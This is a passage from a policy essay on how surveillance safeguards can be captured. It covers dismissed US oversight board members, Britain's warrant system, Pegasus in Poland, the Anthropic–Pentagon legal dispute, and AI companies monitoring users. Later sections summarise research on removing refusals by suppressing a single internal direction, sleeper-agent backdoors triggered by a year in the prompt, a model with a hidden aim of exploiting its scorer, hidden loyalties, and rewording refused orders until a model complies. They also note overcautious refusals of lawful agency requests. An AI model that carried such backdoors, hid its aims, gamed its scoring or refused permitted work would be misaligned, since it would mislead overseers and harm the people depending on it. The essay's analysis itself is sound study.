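The change in emphasis could partly reflect better behaviour by the FBI, which the staff found had followed the search rules 98.5 per cent of the time. The concern about hesitation may also be correct. But in 2026 there were no Democratic members to write a dissent, so readers could not compare the majority's argument with a minority's, as they could in 2023.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a district judge ruled that the president could remove them only for good cause and ordered the board to take them back. An appeals court suspended the order on 1 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Their case became harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give members of the Federal Trade Commission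 the same protection from dismissal. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had supported many independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The appeal was still undecided in mid-November, when the members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Even if the members won, the board might still lack a quorum. Felten could have served only until January 2026, so only LeBlanc would return. He and Williams would make two members, one too few, unless the president appointed someone else.

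### Britain's double lock

Britain makes it hard to dismiss the judges who review surveillance warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive warrants normally need the approval of a minister and then of a senior judge called a judicial commissioner. In an emergency the minister can act first, and a commissioner reviews the decision within three working days. The prime minister appoints commissioners for three years, on the recommendation of senior judges and the lord chancellor, and can generally remove them only if both houses of Parliament agree. A prime minister who wanted compliant commissioners could still wait for their terms to end.

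The commissioners' office also inspects how the agencies handle what they collect. In 2019 it learned that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had been storing intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. Commissioners had been approving warrants based on MI5's assurances that it followed the rules. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 and that the interior ministry had failed to make adequate inquiries, but the tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data. Approval by a judge was a weak safeguard here until an inspector could check the statements in the applications.

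In 2024, Parliament allowed agencies to use a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. According to an official review in 2023, the agencies wanted such data partly to train machine-learning models. Eligibility depends on how private the data is when an agency obtains it, but a model can combine many harmless records into a sensitive conclusion. Dana's public posts about potatoes, her allotment's newsletter and a photograph of a union picnic might each qualify, yet together they might reveal whom she organises with.

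Privacy International concluded in November 2026 that even when the British government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules, so that they use the technology with "few guardrails or consequences". This is too strong if it covers data collection, because the agencies need the same warrants whether a person or a program will read the results. The criticism is stronger for analysis, because the Investigatory Powers Act has no specific rules on AI and many of its safeguards apply when someone selects material to examine. If software read everything and gave an analyst only its conclusions, it might be unclear which step counted as selection.

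### When the overseers answer to the captor

All these safeguards depend on people whom a government may be able to appoint, dismiss, deceive or ignore. In Poland, for example, the security services used Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can read almost everything on a phone, against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to figures the justice minister gave parliament in 2024. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition group's campaign in the 2019 election. The services needed and got court approval, but judges reportedly did not know which tool they were approving. The governing party had also put its justice minister in charge of prosecutions, so the person who could order an investigation belonged to the government under suspicion. The figure became public only after voters had removed that government.

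Defenders of legal safeguards can reply that a captor rarely controls every institution at once. Courts are the best example. American judges restricted the use of tax, health and voter records while the president who wanted them was in office. The main weakness of courts is delay, since ICE had the tax addresses long before a court ruled against the bulk procedure. Courts may also find a violation and leave its results in place. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching Section 702 data for a US resident without a warrant, but allowed prosecutors to use the evidence. A court outside the country is harder for a government to capture. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland's surveillance laws in May 2024, but Polish voters had already removed the government.

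Dividing power between national and local governments works best as a safeguard when the local government has the only copy of the data. When American states withheld their voter rolls, the federal government used commercial copies instead. States can also sue, as twenty did over the Medicaid records, which gives individuals the support of a government with its own lawyers.

Officials have sometimes restrained their own government by refusing to cooperate. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that part of the NSA's secret surveillance programme was legal. President Bush renewed it without him, but agreed to changes after Comey, the head of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign. Four months later, the surveillance court approved a version of some of the disputed collection. Refusal achieved less in 2025, when the acting head of the IRS resigned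 after the Treasury signed the agreement to share addresses with ICE, and the transfer went ahead. In 2004 several senior officials had threatened to leave together in an election year, which a president could not easily hide. If software did their subordinates' work, fewer people would be able to refuse, and this safeguard would be weaker unless the supplier had limited what the software would do.

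An expiry date doesn't require an official to risk a career, but someone still has to stop taking part in the surveillance when the power ends. For Section 702, that would largely be the technology companies. Clayton told Congress that the law needed to be renewed soon in case they refused to comply. Until the old orders expire, the surveillance court can hold a company in contempt for refusing. After that, a company that kept handing over messages without a new order would lose its legal protection and its customers could sue it, so its lawyers would have a reason to refuse.

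## Limits set by AI companies and by the models themselves

A company that supplies AI to a government can try to limit how the government uses it, either through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. In 2026 the American government tried to cut off Anthropic, an AI company, for insisting on two limits, and federal courts have disagreed about whether it could legally do so.

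### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The terms let Claude analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

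In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy location data without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into files on individuals. Amodei also argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and he thought it was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own.

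In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the supply-chain label is meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, while compelling Anthropic to provide Claude would treat it as essential.

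After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that they were "very close". According to the email as reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a blog post sympathetic to the company, Michael wanted only one more change, which was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on bulk collection.

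### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because a different court reviews each statute. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and the government appealed, as Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) reports. She ruled mostly for Anthropic in her final decision on 27 August.

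Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Officials began to call the company a risk only after the argument reached the newspapers. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, the government complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before the designation.

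The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin also held that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not doing that. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, or see what the military asked it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

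### The Washington ruling and the dissent

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that this language covered Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the statute depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives. It therefore did not have to disagree with Lin, who had applied a different statute that required a bad motive.

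The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for worry. Claude had refused requests from staff at one government agency, and there had been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to Mondaq, the court treated the Pentagon's failure to give the required advance notice as a harmless error.

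Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose requests Claude refused, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She added that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that he did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation. These facts make a plan to sabotage the military look very unlikely. They are a weaker answer to the majority's concern that a well-meant limit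 could stop Claude from working at a bad moment, since something like that had happened at the CDC.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban.

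### The government's case

The strongest part of the government's case is about accountability, not sabotage, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or change an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

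Michael said that when he raised possible exceptions in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission when the need arose. An officer facing a missile attack might not have time to call. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he also pointed out that the Pentagon's other suppliers include weapons developers, who cannot build on a model whose maker prohibits its use for weapons.

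These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but they don't justify making a contractor stop using Claude for its own payroll, as Hegseth's announcement implied it would have to. The government conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for that part of the order. The argument from democratic accountability is also weaker for surveillance than for war, because a government that spies on its opponents can damage the elections that are supposed to hold it to account.

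### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published parts of it. The first version allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Its surveillance clause required the military to follow existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The military already had to follow those laws, and the laws allowed the bulk data purchases that worried Amodei, so the clause gave Americans little new protection. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the California court describes.

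After public criticism, OpenAI revised the contract in early March. Under the new text, the military would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further agreement. As written, this came close to Anthropic's first exception. The main gap is the word "intentionally". As under Section 702, agencies can collect Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and officials describe this as incidental. Anthropic had been concerned partly about unintended collection.

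Press reports suggest that other companies accepted weaker terms. Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of its AI in classified systems. Google's agreement reportedly stated that its AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. That statement may influence a cautious official, but Google could do little to enforce it.

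OpenAI also said it would keep control of the safety software around its models. If OpenAI uses that control to block a military request, the Pentagon may be able to designate it too under the Washington ruling, because the majority's reasoning applies to any supplier whose restrictions stop a product from doing what the government wants.

### How much a supplier's refusal protects people

A government that wants to read everyone's messages needs a model that can interpret them. Few companies can build the most capable models, so if they all refused to help, whoever captures a monitoring system could be left without the best tools. Unlike the country's own courts and inspectors, a foreign supplier may also be outside the government's control.

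But the government needs only one supplier to agree. If five companies make good enough models and each has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 per cent. Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic's Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. For some repressive tasks the government doesn't need a supplier's consent, because it can run downloadable models, such as OpenAI's moderation models, on its own machines.

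A supplier's refusal can still delay whoever has captured a system. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and it reportedly kept using the model to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks failed. In a country where the president had just cancelled an election, six months without good software might help the opposition, but only if the supplier could cut off the old model, which Anthropic could not have done.

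Anthropic also could not have known whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. Judge Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that the company could not directly see what the military did with Claude. If the ministry in Dana Orlov's country promised its supplier not to search for union members, and then did so on a secret network, the supplier would probably find out only from a whistleblower. The contract might help that whistleblower, because an official who doesn't want to run the search can say that the terms forbid it.

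The democratic objection to a private veto also applies outside war. Today's supplier may refuse to help with mass surveillance, but another could refuse to serve an agency that was investigating it for fraud. A veto is still less dangerous in one respect than the power it restrains, because a supplier that can only withhold its model cannot search anyone's file. Its veto therefore makes control of the monitoring system less concentrated. The objection is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. If only one company could build a capable enough model, its terms of service would work almost like a law, even though nobody had voted for them.

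A legislature could deal with this by setting the limits itself. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a report from the July hearing, describes a proposal in that year's defence legislation to stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This would protect a company's right to refuse, but the government could still go to a rival.

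### Models that refuse illegal orders

A limit inside the model works even when the company that made the model cannot see what the customer is doing. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should obey their users only within the law. They are concerned about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for a user as readily as they would do a routine task. Their proposal covers central parts of the law, such as constitutional and criminal law, and they think the case for it is especially strong when governments use the agents.

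O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to build obedience to the law into an AI agent before a government deploys it, because laws against abuse have always relied partly on people who may refuse an order. An officer told to jail a critic without charge knows he could go to prison for it, but that threat does not deter an AI agent. If agents replace officers, the threat of punishment restrains only the few people still giving orders, and they may have immunity.

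This answers part of the democratic objection, because the limits come from legislatures and courts instead of a company. It is also close to what the Pentagon said it wanted, a model that would do everything lawful. But such a model would not have been a substitute for Anthropic's exception for surveillance. If the law lets an agency buy location data and search it for protesters, a law-following model will help. If a captured parliament made it a crime to belong to Dana's union, the model might help find the members, unless its designers had told it to put constitutional rights above a new statute. Someone would also have to decide which rights those were and whose interpretation counted.

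Many orders are hard to classify as lawful or unlawful. Suppose an officer asks a model to list the phones near a railway depot on Tuesday night. This is lawful with a warrant and may be illegal without one, and the model has only the officer's word that a judge approved it. If the model accepts that word, it will refuse only officers who admit they have no warrant. It would be much harder to deceive if it checked a public court log like the one Frankle and colleagues designed.

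Someone who has captured a system can also reword a refused order until the model complies. If the model refuses an illegal order 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A human clerk would remember the first request and might report it. Designers could add a similar safeguard by sending a record of each refusal to an inspector, but it would work only if the captor had no power over the inspector.

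A model could also do serious harm by refusing a lawful order. The disease agency's trouble with Claude suggests how this might happen, because a question about a dangerous virus can look the same whether it comes from a government scientist or a terrorist. Human officers make mistakes separately, but thousands of copies of one model may all refuse the same order at once. If that happened during an epidemic or an attack, people could die. An emergency override would help, but it has the same weakness as in Bostrom's standby plan. Keeping enough trained staff to do the job without the model would also help, but it would reduce the savings from using AI.

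### Retraining and hidden loyalties

Whoever controls a model's training can remove its limits. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model, they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether it refused a harmful request. Suppressing this pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing and did little damage to their other abilities. A government with a copy of a model could do the same. It might also compel the company to retrain the model, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

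A limit built into an AI model works best against users who cannot change the model, such as a police officer or a mid-level minister. It offers little protection against a ruler who controls the developer and can have the model retrained. But retraining takes skilled people, and they would learn what the ruler is planning if he asked them to remove the rule against helping with illegal arrests.

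Someone could also give a model a loyalty hidden from its users, as the company head does in Davidson and colleagues' account of AI-enabled coups. The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude involves the same technical possibility, although the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had tried.

Tests for hidden behaviour exist but are immature. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Training that provoked bad behaviour to correct it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. A secret loyalty might have a trigger that is even harder to guess, such as an order from one particular person.

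Inspectors do better when they can see how a developer made a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim, to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The test was small, with four teams and one model, and a developer with a real secret would try harder to hide it. The result still suggests that a government should not rely on conversations with a model to find out whose interests it serves, and that citizens need an inspector who can study the internal workings and training data of the models their government uses.

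The inspector would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one that passed. This is relatively easy, because a short code calculated from the model's files would change if anyone retrained the model. But she would need to check that code on the machines where the model runs, and the owner of a military network could refuse her access.

### AI companies as monitors of their users

The companies that write these limits also run their own monitoring systems. When Dana asks a chatbot how much ammonium nitrate to put on her potatoes, the company stores the question, links it to her account, and may run software that estimates whether she is dangerous. It can then warn her, close the account or tell the police. One company carries out all four stages of monitoring, so control is highly concentrated.

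According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company's systems detect that a user may be planning to harm someone else, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may inform the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

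American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to search for it. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many as in the first half of 2024. Much of the rise may reflect more users and more uploaded images rather than more abuse. Government requests for user information were much rarer. According to Forbes, OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts.

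This monitoring can prevent harm. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed to be working for the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts and warned the victims. Failures to report can also have very serious consequences. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over conversations about gun violence, but decided the case did not meet its standard for telling the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its rules for contacting the police.

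Looser rules will also cause more innocent people to be reported to the police. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If reviewers wrongly reported only one user in a million each week, the police would receive about 42,000 mistaken reports a year. Conversations do give reviewers some context, though. The chatbot is the first system in Dana's story to have information about the potatoes, so a reviewer would probably close her case in a minute.

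The same context would make these records very valuable to anyone who captured the system. People write things to chatbots that they would not tell a friend. Dana may have asked about her health, her debts and the rules for calling a strike. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It published the figure to explain how it was improving its responses, but software that can pick out those users could be changed to pick out users who are planning a protest. If the software is a model that follows a written policy, this might require rewriting only a few sentences of the policy.

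The company's monitoring could be captured by any of the four routes. An invader or a new regime could seize the company's servers in its territory. Intruders might not need much skill. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet. An employee who reviews flagged conversations could look up a former partner, as police officers have done with number plates. The company's owners could change what the software looks for, or a government could order them to, perhaps in secret.

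Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. OpenAI normally erases a deleted conversation within 30 days. In May 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered the company to preserve, as evidence, conversations it would otherwise have erased. The duty to keep new ones lasted until late September. Anthropic has said it may keep conversations its software flags as violations for up to two years, and their risk scores for up to seven. This helps it recognise repeat offenders, but anyone who later took control of the system would also get several years of scores.

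Companies monitor their government customers much less closely than commercial ones. The commercial version of Claude has software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. According to Judge Lin's ruling, Claude Gov also gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep secrets from a supplier. Under the same arrangement in Dana's country, the company might notice Dana asking about fertiliser but not the ministry using its model to find her union.
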